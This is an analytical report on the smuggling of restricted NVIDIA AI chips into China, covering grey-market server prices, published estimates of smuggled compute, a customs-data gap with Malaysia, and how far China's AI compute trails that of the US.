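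Smugglers also want payment for the risk of prison, since conspiring to break US export controls carries a sentence of up to 20 years. No formula gives the value of that risk, but the head of a firm that monitors the chip trade told Gerut that "the money is just too good." If a server sells for $3.2 million and its seller loses 43% of shipments, each delivery leaves more than $2 million to divide among everyone involved.

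Scarcity explains how sellers can ask so much. A buyer will pay up to what the chips are worth to it, and a company that can rent the same chips abroad has little reason to pay more than renting would cost. At $3.2 million a server, each chip costs $400,000. Spreading this over five years at 70% utilisation gives

$400,000 ÷ (5 × 8,760 × 0.7) ≈ $13 per hour

before electricity and upkeep. B200s rented for $6.62 to $8.92 an hour in early December, depending on the index, and a B300 is only a somewhat better chip. September's price of $2 million works out at about $8 an hour, when a B200 rented for $6.75. Grey-market servers were therefore already a little dearer than renting, and by November they were far dearer. The quotes make commercial sense only for buyers who can't rent abroad or must have the chips in China.

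Enforcement raises grey-market prices by making each shipment riskier and by cutting off alternatives. The November rule on remote access cut off an alternative and sent some customers who had rented in Malaysia or Singapore looking for hardware at home. Earlier, in June 2026, James linked the tripling of A100 server prices to a smuggling crackdown and a customs freeze. Buyers who could not get newer chips bid up the old ones and converted gaming GPUs for AI work.

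The premium is much larger for new chips. If the $82,000 A100 server held eight chips, it cost about $33,000 per H100e. The B300 servers in November came to $150,000 to $190,000 per H100e. Some of that gap reflects the five months between the quotes and demand for work that needs the B300's memory and fast links. But a fivefold difference is also reason to suspect some vendors were asking for more than anyone had paid.

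### What the buyer goes without

NVIDIA says it gives diverted systems no service or support. The buyer can't return a faulty module or ask NVIDIA's engineers why a cluster keeps crashing, and has to rely on local repairers and grey-market spare parts. If 9% of chips fail each year, the upper limit from Meta's training records, and none are replaced, a stock of chips would deliver about a fifth less computing over five years. That would raise the cost from $13 an hour to about $16.

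Delivery is also uncertain. The buyers waiting for the 56 intercepted servers did not get them, and a customer who pays a deposit has no authorised seller to complain to. Servers may also be fake, and if a newspaper can't verify one on offer, a small company may not be able to before paying either. NVIDIA's planned location software would add another risk, at least for new systems, if it works and smugglers can't disable it.

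Large matched clusters are probably the hardest to buy. If each of the nearly 400 servers in the *New York Times* report holds eight chips, they contain about 3,200, a fifth of the number Meta used to train Llama 3. Those chips are spread over at least three generations or versions and several sites, so they could serve many users but would be a poor substitute for a single training cluster. Still, $510 million of servers in a few weeks, if prosecutors are right, would be enough for a large cluster, so a well-connected buyer may be able to get one.

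### Who buys anyway

Chinese universities and other research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026, according to C4ADS. The chips were part of much larger contracts, and most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. Yang (2026) reports in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* that some were on a US blacklist. A laboratory that needs only a few chips, or that works on something it can't send to a foreign data centre, will mind the premium less than a company that needs thousands.

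C4ADS covered about six months and counted only chips named in the documents, so the true number is almost certainly higher. The average of about $30,000 a chip is close to what an H100 costs in the US, so either the universities bought older or weaker models, or they paid modest premiums before the 2026 squeeze.

Data-centre companies buy far more. The borrowers in the Shanghai and Anhui filings make their money by renting out computing power, and they were able to finance restricted servers through ordinary Chinese lenders. The lenders reported the serial numbers to the authorities, which suggests neither side saw much legal risk in owning the chips.

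The evidence about leading AI developers is weaker. The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek had built a new model with thousands of chips that were taken apart abroad and brought into China. China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) reports that DeepSeek did not comment and that NVIDIA said such smuggling "seems far-fetched". No loan filing or court case has confirmed The Information's report. The records at the Shanghai site make the method seem less implausible than it did then, but they do not involve DeepSeek.

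Chinese buyers also have competition. One Shenzhen vendor told the *Washington Post* that Russians and Iranians buy NVIDIA chips there too, according to *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026).

### Will the November premium last?

The price rise in Shenzhen may be brief. The remote-access rule and NVIDIA's halt to H200 shipments became public a day apart, which gave vendors good reason to raise their prices and see who would pay. The rule had also pushed B300s onto the market outside China. As prices fall abroad and rise in Shenzhen, smugglers make more profit on each server, so they should bring in more.

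However, that supply may have trouble getting in. NVIDIA has reportedly halted server shipments to four South-East Asian countries, says Stan, and some of the known routes began there. The Supermicro prosecution and the inquiries into Megaspeed also make it harder for an intermediary to place a large order without being questioned. Surplus B300s can also go to lawful buyers, since data centres in Asia are already offering spare capacity to American customers.

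The September price is the best reason to expect a lasting premium. A B300 server in Shenzhen cost $2 million that month, already more than three times the US price, two months before the rule. The shortage therefore began before the rule, and reversing November's jump would still leave prices well above the old range of 1.5 to 2 times the US price. A return to that range would probably require licensed sales of good chips to resume, remote access to reopen, or Chinese chips to become good enough to replace the B300.

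Prices could also rise further. The rule's grace period for existing rentals runs until February 2027, so many Chinese customers probably still had their rented chips when the vendors gave their November quotes. If they lose access in February, more of them will look for hardware in China. But if licences come through or operators ignore the deadline, the November quotes will probably turn out to be a peak.

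## How many chips have been smuggled into China

Court cases and loan records show that restricted chips reach China, but nobody has counted them all. Published totals are extrapolated from known cases. The most detailed estimate, in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026), is that computing power equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

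The researchers used Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly picks a random value for each uncertain input, within a range they consider plausible, and calculates the total each time. The median total is the central estimate, and the spread of the totals shows how uncertain it is.

Epoch made two separate estimates this way, one of chips diverted from the lawful supply chain and one of chips resold inside China. Nearly every smuggled chip should pass through both stages, so the two totals should roughly agree.

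### Chips that left the lawful supply chain

The diversion estimate starts from a list of publicly alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, excluding attempts known to have failed. These cases total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents (H100e). Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of that computing power. The other ten range from a college student's six chips to about 10,000 H100s linked to the company Aperia.

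The larger of the two is the Supermicro case, which Epoch AI lists at 80,000 chips or 141,000 H100e. The other is Megaspeed, at 50,000 chips or 111,000 H100e. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA GPUs by November 2025, but NVIDIA found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, and the 50,000 is the difference.

Chips missing from a data centre in Malaysia may not have gone to China, so the simulation allows for anywhere from none to all 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips to have arrived there. For Supermicro, it allows for $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion worth of servers, because most of the servers went to China, according to the indictment. Epoch then applies a general discount for false or exaggerated reports, assuming a median accuracy of 80%.

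The last step is to account for undetected smuggling. Epoch AI assumes that public cases cover about a quarter of the true total. Its main text gives a range of 10% to 80% for this detection rate, with a median of 25%, while a note gives 10% to 60%, with a median of 24.5%. The difference hardly affects the central estimate of smuggled chips, but a maximum of 60% instead of 80% would raise the low end.

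No one has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch based its figure partly on the detection rates for tax evasion, which it puts at 25%, and corporate fraud, which it puts at 33%. It expects a higher rate than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. That is a reasonable argument for a rate well above zero, but it gives little basis for choosing between 15% and 50%.

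The calculation is roughly

alleged total × share of reports that are accurate ÷ detection rate

The table keeps the accuracy at 80% and varies only the detection rate. The middle column counts all 282,000 alleged H100e. The right-hand column uses the middle of the ranges for Supermicro and Megaspeed, which lowers the alleged total to about 191,000.

| Detection rate | Every alleged chip counted (H100e) | Two largest cases at mid-range (H100e) |
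|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.26 million | 1.53 million |
| 25% | 900,000 | 610,000 |
| 80% | 280,000 | 190,000 |

The simulation estimated that a median of 530,000 H100e were diverted, with an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Varying only the detection rate, as in the right-hand column, gives almost the same range. Better evidence about how many cases stay hidden would therefore narrow the estimate much more than better evidence about any single case.

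Using one detection rate for all smuggling is also questionable, because large schemes are presumably harder to hide. At a rate of 25%, three chips go undetected for every one detected. Two schemes dominate the known cases, so the undetected cases would have to include several more of that size or a very large number of small ones. If half of large-scale smuggling is detected but only a tenth of small-scale smuggling, the same mid-range figures give a total of about 500,000 H100e.

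Some large schemes may still be under investigation, though. Epoch AI points out that a long time passed between the US government's hold on the Supermicro shipments and the indictment that made the allegations public.

The two largest entries may also be too high. The Supermicro figure works out at about $31,000 per chip, including each chip's share of the server, and assumes that half the chips were B200s. That price seems low, since an eight-chip B300 server cost more than $60,000 per chip in the US in 2026. A higher price would mean fewer chips for the same $2.5 billion.

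The list may also count some chips twice. Epoch treated Megaspeed and the buyer in the Supermicro case as separate companies with separate suppliers, but some of the 50,000 missing chips may be in the Supermicro servers that prosecutors now link to Megaspeed.

### Sales inside China

The resale estimate relies on reporters who contacted vendors. A *Wall Street Journal* investigation in July 2024 found more than 70 distributors, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 stores a month later. One vendor said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order for 2,000. The *Financial Times* later reported that more than $1 billion of chips reached China between April and July 2025, during the H20 ban. One seller, Gate of the Era, accounted for almost $400 million of that.

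From reports like these, Epoch AI estimates

number of vendors × chips sold per vendor ÷ share of chips sold through vendors

Epoch's estimate for 2024 assumes 38 to 150 vendors, each selling roughly 200 to 12,000 chips a year. To account for buyers who arrange their own imports, Epoch divides total vendor sales by the share of smuggled chips that vendors and brokers handle. It thinks this share is about 82%, with a range of 57% to 96%, because sellers in China can advertise openly and every diversion case known at the time had involved a middleman.

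Ranges this wide are best averaged by ratio, so that the middle value is as many times larger than the bottom as the top is larger than the middle. This gives about 75 vendors selling 1,560 chips each:

75 × 1,560 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 143,000 chips

A vendor at the top of the range sells nearly eight times as many chips as a typical vendor. A few such vendors can push the total far above 143,000, which is why the resale estimate has such a high upper end.

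Fewer reporters counted vendors in 2025, so Epoch widened its range for the number of vendors to between 20 and 200. It also raised the maximum sales per vendor during the H20 ban to allow for sellers as large as Gate of the Era. Its resale-based estimate for 2024 and 2025 together was 700,000 H100 equivalents, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Vendor counts are weak evidence of volume. A store that advertises B200s may have none in stock, and several stores may offer the same batch. Counts also miss some sellers, because those with regular customers have no need to advertise or speak to a journalist.

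### Combining the two estimates

Epoch AI combined the two estimates by repeatedly drawing a random result from each and averaging them. It gave more weight to the diversion estimate because indictments contain specific quantities. Even so, the combined median of 660,000 is closer to the resale estimate of 700,000 than to the diversion estimate of 530,000.

This happens because both distributions are lopsided, with a floor not far below the median and a long tail of very high results. Suppose each side were equally likely to give 300,000, 500,000 or 1 million, so both medians were 500,000. Averaging one result from each side gives nine equally likely values, which in thousands are 300, 400, 400, 500, 650, 650, 750, 750 and 1,000. The median rises to 650,000 because a high result on one side outweighs a low one on the other.

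Averaging also makes extreme totals less likely. In the example, each side has a one-in-three chance of giving 1 million, but the average has only a one-in-nine chance of reaching it. Epoch's combined interval is therefore narrower than either side's, measured as the ratio of its top to its bottom.

Epoch's narrower range of 290,000 to 1.6 million is justified only to the extent that the two estimates behind it rest on independent evidence. Five cases appear on both of Epoch's lists, and some of the chips the *Financial Times* found on sale may have been in servers from the Supermicro scheme. Epoch acknowledges this overlap. If it is large, both estimates could be wrong in the same direction, and the range is too narrow.

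### How the estimate compares with earlier ones

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist made the first careful estimate in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They modelled two routes. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers outside China and send them on. In the other, a real cloud company acts as a front, buying many chips directly from a manufacturer and passing on some of them. Their median estimate for 2024 was about 140,000 chips, within a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

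CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Among listings that gave the seller's stock, those for complete servers averaged about 1,200 GPUs and those for cards averaged about 400. Together, the listings implied that about 100,000 H100s were for sale in December 2024. CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable. A stock of 100,000 unsold chips would be surprisingly large if only 140,000 arrived that year, so either more chips came in or sellers exaggerated their stock.

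ChinaTalk added its own simulated estimate for 2025 to the CNAS figure for 2024, giving a total of 452,000 H100e, with an interval of about 194,000 to 1.3 million. The table shows the medians from Epoch's comparison.

| Period | Earlier estimate, chips | Epoch, chips | Earlier estimate, H100e | Epoch, H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 136,000 (CNAS) | 169,000 | 103,000 (CNAS) | 159,000 |
| 2025 | 216,000 (ChinaTalk) | 280,000 | 312,000 (ChinaTalk) | 480,000 |
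| Both years | 378,000 (the two combined) | 466,000 | 452,000 (ChinaTalk) | 663,000 |

The medians for single years do not add up exactly to the median for both years combined, which is normal for lopsided distributions. In its total, ChinaTalk also counted each of the 140,000 chips from 2024 as a full H100e, although CNAS had assumed that about a third were weaker A100s.

Epoch AI attributes its higher H100e figures mainly to the mix of chips it assumed. For 2024 it assumed that about 83% of smuggled chips were H100s or H200s, against 67% for CNAS. For 2025 it assumed that about half were Blackwell chips, a larger share than ChinaTalk assumed. Some evidence for this came from the *Financial Times* report on B200s and from Megaspeed's missing chips, most of which seem to be Blackwells.

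The mix of chips explains only part of the gap. For 2025, Epoch's estimate averages about 1.7 H100e per smuggled chip, 19% more than ChinaTalk's average of about 1.4. Epoch also counted 30% more chips, which accounts for more than half of the disagreement for that year.

All three estimates are well within one another's intervals, but they share much of their evidence and some of their method, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS total, and Epoch took its 2024 vendor numbers and its general range for sales per vendor from CNAS. A mistake in CNAS's assumptions about vendors would affect all three.

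The estimates are also sensitive to single discoveries. ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 was 240,000 H100e before the Supermicro indictment and 312,000 after it. That one case raised the estimate by 30%, even though the simulation was already supposed to account for undetected smuggling.

### The gap in Malaysia's trade records

Customs records provide a check that does not depend on indictments or vendors. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (September 2026), Isabel Juniewicz of Epoch AI compared the two countries' records of their server trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap is what one would expect if smugglers hid the servers from Malaysian customs but declared them in China, where they have less reason to hide them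 because selling the chips is legal.

Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes servers that had arrived in Malaysia from one Asian country and were about to leave for another, falsely declared as electric components. If they had got through, Malaysia would not have recorded a server export. The authorities did not disclose the destination, so the shipment may not have been going to China.

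Lawful trade can produce mismatches too. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they think the goods are going. If a Malaysian factory sends a server to China through Singapore, China may record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Singapore. Goods that pass through a free-trade zone may be missing from one country's figures. The two countries may also classify the same machine differently or record it in different years. Import values normally include freight and insurance, but these usually add only a few per cent, which is too little to explain the gap between $0.6 billion and $3.8 billion.

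Nor does every server contain a restricted chip. Some of the $3.8 billion could be ordinary servers, or servers with lawfully imported H20s.

If the whole gap was smuggled AI servers, they amounted to roughly 130,000 to 180,000 H100e. The lower figure assumes $25,000 per H100, the price in some of Epoch's smaller cases, and the higher figure uses Epoch's conversion for the Supermicro servers. That is a fifth to a quarter of the 660,000 estimate, a plausible share for one of several routes. The two estimates can't be added together because some chips are probably counted in both.

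Malaysia had enough hardware to supply such a trade. Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025 alone, up from $3.4 million in March 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. At that rate, two months of imports from Taiwan would exceed the two-year gap with China. Some commentators took the surge as a sign of smuggling, but Malaysia was also building data centres.

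The 50 shipments that C4ADS traced were worth only 0.4% of the gap. Either the trade statistics overstate the smuggling, or investigators who trace individual shipments see very little of it. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases make the second explanation more likely, since each involves more than a hundred times the value of all 50 shipments combined.

### What is known about 2026

No published estimate covers 2026. In September, *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* (Ferreira, 2026) covered a report on sales to China worth billions of dollars. A dollar total is a poor guide to quantity because prices differ so much between countries. $1 billion buys about 36,000 H100e at the US price of an eight-chip B300 server, but only about 9,000 at the September price in Shenzhen.

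Investigators have located only a small fraction of the hardware that the estimates imply. The loan filings linked to Alice Huang and the Taiwanese case described earlier involve fewer than 500 servers that reached China. If each server holds eight chips, the total is about 5,000 H100e, less than 1% of Epoch's central estimate, and some of the servers arrived before 2026.

It is also unclear whether smuggling is growing or shrinking. According to Epoch AI's figures, it roughly tripled between 2024 and 2025, partly because the H20 ban gave Chinese buyers more reason to use smugglers. In April, Epoch thought recent prosecutions might reduce smuggling and looser export rules might also affect it. Since then, the scarcity of lawful chips and the November rule on remote access have probably raised demand for smuggled ones. The high prices in Shenzhen do not show whether more or fewer chips are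 arriving.

If smugglers moved as much computing power into China in 2026 as in 2025, the total would reach about 1.1 million H100e by the end of the year. At half that pace, it would reach about 900,000. Both figures are within Epoch's interval for the end of 2025, so the uncertainty about past smuggling is larger than the amount that another year at the 2025 pace would add.

### How much computing power this is

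Epoch AI calculates that the 660,000 H100e of smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025, not counting chips rented abroad. The share would be about a fifth at the bottom of the interval and more than half at the top. ChinaTalk's estimates are lower for smuggling and higher for Chinese-made chips, which gives a share of about a quarter.

Smuggled chips probably matter more for training than for inference. CNAS estimated that they made up 10% of the training capacity China acquired in 2024 but 6% of the inference capacity. The H20s that China could buy legally were mainly useful for inference, so smuggled H100s filled a larger gap in training.

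Chips smuggled into China made up about 3% of the world's computing power at the end of 2025, roughly as much as the American company xAI had. In October 2023, CNAS (2023) suggested that smugglers could take at most about 4% of the world's AI chip production in 2025. The two percentages measure different things (total computing power and one year's chip production), but smuggling appears to have grown to a scale that had seemed close to the upper limit two years earlier.

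The chipmaker Broadcom shipped Google's TPUs at a rate of 2 million H100e a quarter in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At that rate, the chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 equal about one month of TPU shipments, and Epoch's interval runs from two weeks to ten and a half weeks. The comparison somewhat overstates Google's relative scale, because it sets two years of smuggling against a later quarter in which TPU shipments had just doubled.

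Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, published before the 660,000 estimate, similarly concluded that smuggling was unlikely to provide the millions of chips China would need to come close to the largest US cloud companies. Even 1.6 million H100e would not bring China close to them. The smuggled chips are also divided among many owners, while xAI and Google can use hundreds of thousands of chips on a single project.

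## How far deployed compute trails the frontier

Comparing smuggled chips with Google's TPU shipments shows a gap in quantity. In public debate, people more often describe the gap in years, and "years behind" can mean three different things.

*Launch delay* is the time from a chip's announcement until data centres run it in volume and developers finish models on it. Even the richest buyers face it. *Hardware age* is the average time since the chips in a stock were sold, weighted by computing power. *Compute lag* is how many years ago the leader had as much compute as a given buyer has now.

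The three measures can differ widely for the same company. A start-up with a thousand new B300s has a hardware age close to zero, but OpenAI had that much compute years ago. Google owned more compute than any other company in late 2025 but was still running some very old TPUs.

### From a chip's launch to a finished model

Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200 and B300, is the latest one old enough to trace from start to finish.

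| Step | Date | Months since March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA shows the B200 | March 2024 | 0 |
| First shipments | Late 2024 | 7–9 |
| Blackwell brings in $11 billion, about a third of data-centre revenue | Quarter to January 2025 | 10 |
| Blackwell brings in nearly 70% of data-centre computing revenue | Quarter to April 2025 | 13 |
| Two very large Blackwell sites start running | September–October 2025 | 18–19 |
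| Shipments outside China reach 3 million chips | October 2025 | 19 |
| First long training runs at those sites finish | Around spring 2026 (estimate) | 24–25 |

*AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) gives the shipping and revenue dates. The two large sites are SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee and a site in Abilene, Texas, that Oracle runs for OpenAI. Epoch AI's record of the largest data centres shows no working capacity at Colossus 2 on 8 September 2025 and 280,000 H100e on 19 October. Abilene went from zero in late June to 130,000 H100e in late September and 510,000 by the following May.

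Installing chips in a finished building is fairly quick. In May 2025 CoreWeave took about three months to start earning money from hardware it had received, and by late 2025 it took only weeks, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

Buildings and their power and cooling equipment usually take much longer. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* tracks a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia through satellite images. One building there was structurally complete except for several cooling towers in February 2025, but did not reach full capacity until about May 2026. On average, Huawei's buildings at the site took about two years from the start of shell construction to full operation. Some American sites have been as slow. Google's Fort Wayne site had no working chips in September 2024 and still had none in March 2026.

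These waits can overlap, because a company can start constructing a building before the chips for it exist. If it waits until a chip ships and construction takes two years, the building will be finished as the next generation arrives, judging by the gap between Blackwell and Rubin.

Training adds a further wait. Alderson (2025) estimates in *Are we dismissing AI spend before the 6x lands?* that it takes six months or more to go from switching on a chip to finishing a model. The spring 2026 date in the table depends on this one commentator's rough estimate. Smaller Blackwell clusters were running earlier in 2025, so the first models trained on them could have been ready by the end of that year.

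The first models from very large Blackwell clusters therefore appeared about two years after NVIDIA announced Blackwell and about a year and a half after it first shipped. Epoch AI notes that NVIDIA had recently begun shipping Rubin but had recognised no revenue from it by the end of its July 2026 quarter. If Rubin follows Blackwell's schedule, models from large Rubin clusters would appear in early 2028. Lacking Rubin chips in December 2026 has therefore not yet put a developer behind on finished models.

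### How old the world's AI chips are

Most AI chips in the world are very new, because sales have grown so fast. Suppose that the computing power sold each year grows by a factor *g* and that owners never retire a chip. The total stock then also grows by *g* a year, so *T* years ago it was smaller by a factor of g multiplied by itself *T* times. Every chip in that earlier stock is now more than *T* years old, which gives

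share older than T years = 1 ÷ gᵀ

Adding up this share over all values of *T* from zero upwards gives the average age:

mean age = 1 ÷ ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. At 2.5, the mean age is 1 ÷ 0.916, or 1.1 years. Half of all compute is about nine months old or less, and 1 ÷ 2.5³, or 6%, is more than three years old.

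The formula can be checked against Epoch AI's estimates of sales by chip type, which cover early 2022 to late 2025. Estimated sales up to September 2025 total 16.5 million H100e.

| | Mean age | Half of compute is newer than | Share over three years old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, growth of 3.3 a year | 0.8 years | 7 months | 3% |
| Formula, growth of 2.5 a year | 1.1 years | 9 months | 6% |
| Formula, growth of 1.3 a year | 3.8 years | 32 months | 46% |
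| Sales data, September 2025 | 0.8 years | 7–8 months | 1% |

The real stock was younger than the formula predicts at a growth rate of 2.5, because it also reflects the 2023 boom. The formula fits well at 3.3, Epoch's average growth rate for the whole period since 2022. The 1% is probably too low, since the data leave out everything sold before 2022 and cover Amazon, AMD and Huawei only from 2024. But even several hundred thousand missing H100e would raise it by only a few percentage points.

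The next table divides the same 16.5 million H100e by type of chip.

| Chips | H100e sold by September 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A100 and A800 | 0.3 million | 2% |
| H100, H200, H800 and H20 | 4.6 million | 28% |
| B200 and B300 | 5.7 million | 35% |
| Google TPUs | 2.8 million | 17% |
| Amazon's own chips | 1.5 million | 9% |
| AMD | 1.0 million | 6% |
| Huawei Ascend | 0.6 million | 3% |

NVIDIA sold about a million A100s and A800s from 2022 onwards, but they make up only 2% of the world's AI computing power. If the world's stock grows 2.5-fold in 2026, from roughly 20 million H100 equivalents, it will reach about 50 million by the end of the year. The whole Hopper generation would then make up about 9% of it, and the A100s and A800s less than 1%.

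A chip's launch date is a poor guide to the age of the units in use. NVIDIA launched the H100 in 2022 but sold half of its H100s and H200s after the middle of 2024, so a typical one was no more than about two and a half years old at the end of 2026. If its first owner keeps it for five years, it will reach the used market around 2029, nearly seven years after the H100 first shipped.

#### What the sales data leave out

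Epoch AI tries to count chips when they are delivered and ready to install, which can be well before they run. In its newsletter, it estimated total sales by the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million H100e. About 16 million would have been running if installation took one quarter, and about 12 million if it took two. Even a short delay leaves a large share of compute idle when the stock triples in a year, as it did in 2025.

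Chips also take time to install, so running chips are slightly older on average than all chips sold. At a growth rate of 2.5, a three-month delay raises the mean age of running chips from 1.1 years to about 1.3.

For individual chips and quarters, the top of Epoch's uncertainty range is typically about twice the bottom. The Blackwell estimate can be checked directly against NVIDIA's own figure. The model in You et al. gave 2.5 million chips by October 2025, while NVIDIA reported 3 million outside China. Using NVIDIA's figure would make the world's stock even younger. Epoch also doesn't account for retired chips or smaller makers such as Cerebras and Groq. Retirements hardly matter at present growth rates, because so few chips are old enough to retire.

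### How much compute the used market can supply

While the world's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, used chips can supply only a small share of it. If every owner sold its chips after exactly three years, and every chip found a buyer, used chips would make up about 6% of the total. The share would be 2.6% if owners waited four years and 1% if they waited five. The real share is lower because most owners keep old chips and rent them out.

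That small share could still be a lot of hardware. One per cent of 50 million H100e is 500,000, slightly more than ChinaTalk's estimate of all the foreign chips China had bought lawfully. A university or start-up may need only a few dozen chips, so the used market can be important to such buyers even if it is a tiny part of the world total.

The amount of older hardware is also about to rise steeply. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold 1.6 million H100e by the end of 2023 and 6.9 million by the end of 2024. The total reached roughly 20 million by the end of 2025. Minus any chips that fail, these are the amounts that will be more than three years old at the end of 2026, 2027 and 2028 respectively. Most of the potential supply for the used market is therefore not yet that old.

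If sales growth slowed to a factor of 1.3 a year, old chips would make up much more of the total. The formula gives a mean age of 3.8 years, with 46% of compute more than three years old. Ignoring retirements is less reasonable here, because many chips would reach the end of their lives. If every owner scrapped its chips at six years, the mean age would be 2.2 years and 31% of compute would be more than three years old.

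The used market would become a major source of compute only some years after a slowdown in sales growth, because the stock would still contain all the chips from the boom. If annual growth in sales dropped overnight from 2.5x to 1.3x, the share of compute more than three years old would rise from 6% to 8% after one year, 12% after two and 19% after three.

### Turning a gap in quantity into years

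Epoch AI estimates in its newsletter that OpenAI had about 100,000 H100e at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, based mainly on the electrical capacity that OpenAI disclosed. A developer with 100,000 H100e at the end of 2025 therefore had a two-year compute lag behind OpenAI, even if all its chips were new.

When the leader's history is less well known, a formula can stand in for it. If the leader's compute grows by a factor *g* a year and the buyer has 1/*k* as much, then

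compute lag = ln k ÷ ln g

The developer in the example had one-seventeenth of OpenAI's compute, which was growing about fourfold a year. The formula gives a lag of ln 17 ÷ ln 4, or 2.0 years, which matches the historical record. By the same formula, xAI, with 600,000 to 700,000 H100e, was about eight months behind OpenAI.

Few companies are this close to the frontier. The five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta) probably used a little under half of the world's running compute at the end of 2025. Ownership is even more concentrated. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the compute sold by then, up from 63% in early 2024.

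#### China and the United States

Epoch AI used customs records and figures for domestic production to estimate where AI chips end up. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the US and about 10% to China, including the chips that China makes itself. The US therefore has 7.2 times as much:

ln 7.2 ÷ ln 2.5 ≈ 2.2 years

This estimate assumes that American compute grew steadily by a factor of 2.5 a year. It grew faster in 2024 and 2025, which shortens the lag. If the national shares applied to the 20 million H100 equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025, China had about 2 million. At a 72% share, the US would have passed 2 million around April 2024, when world sales reached about 2.8 million. That puts China about 1.7 years behind at the end of 2025.

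If compute grows more slowly, the same gap in quantity becomes a longer lag in years. If US compute grew 1.3 times per year, having 7.2 times as much compute as China would put the US 7.5 years ahead, even though China would have lost no chips. The lag can therefore increase because the leader's growth slows, as well as because the follower has less compute.

National shares also count chips by where they are located, regardless of who uses them. ChinaTalk counted by user and estimated about 2.8 million H100e for China, with a range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. About 1 million H100e were rented abroad, which leaves roughly 1.8 million in China, close to what Epoch's 10% implies. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, China's lag would be about 1.8 years with the rented chips and 2.3 years without them.

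On ChinaTalk's central estimate, China would therefore fall about half a year further behind if the November rule ended all remote access and Chinese companies found no replacement. The uncertainty is larger than this effect, since ChinaTalk's range for the total corresponds to a lag of 1.2 to 2.3 years.

Smuggling has little effect on the estimated lag. Customs records may miss some smuggled chips, but adding Epoch's entire central estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e to China's 2 million would shorten the 2.2-year lag by about 0.3 years.

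China's lag could grow if it has to rely on its own chips. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as NVIDIA in 2026, and perhaps about 1% as much in 2028 if it has no foreign memory. If NVIDIA's output grows 2.5-fold a year, Huawei's production would be at least 3.5 years behind NVIDIA's in 2026 and about 5 years behind in 2028.

Memory and chip design both contribute to NVIDIA's lead over Huawei. Epoch AI expects that by 2028 NVIDIA will have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, which would give it about a hundred times as much compute in total. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply, it would produce only about 11% as much compute as NVIDIA.

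Epoch AI finds that Chinese AI models have trailed American ones by an average of only seven months since 2023. The compute figures above do not forecast how far behind Chinese models will be.

### Huawei's Horinger site and the largest data centres

A country can have a lot of compute in total but no single site large enough for the biggest training runs. Epoch AI therefore compared Huawei's Horinger data centre with Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world. Horinger had about 81,000 H100e in August 2026, or 7% as much as Colossus 2. With the growth rate of world sales, its compute lag is

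ln (1 ÷ 0.07) ÷ ln 2.5 ≈ 2.9 years

The figure of 2.9 years is too long, because the comparison is with the world's largest site, and the record for a single site has grown faster than world sales. According to Epoch AI, that record has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, Horinger is 2.2 years behind. The lag can also be measured more directly. The largest site in August 2024 was a Google site with 80,000 H100e, and Horinger reached that size almost exactly two years later.

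Alibaba's data centre at Zhangbei is larger than Horinger, with 130,000 H100e in January 2026 according to Epoch's records. The American record passed that level between September 2024 and February 2025, so Zhangbei was about a year behind. A site in Malaysia, DayOne Nusajaya, was larger than both, with 280,000 H100e. It would have been attractive to Chinese companies looking to rent, but the records do not list its users.

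China may have larger sites that outsiders haven't found. The Federal Reserve (2026), using Epoch's data on AI clusters up to July 2025, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because they cover only systems that researchers could verify. The estimate for Horinger is indirect. Epoch uses signs such as moving cooling fans and parked cars to judge whether a building is running, then estimates its computing power from its cooling equipment, company statements and the chips available at the time.

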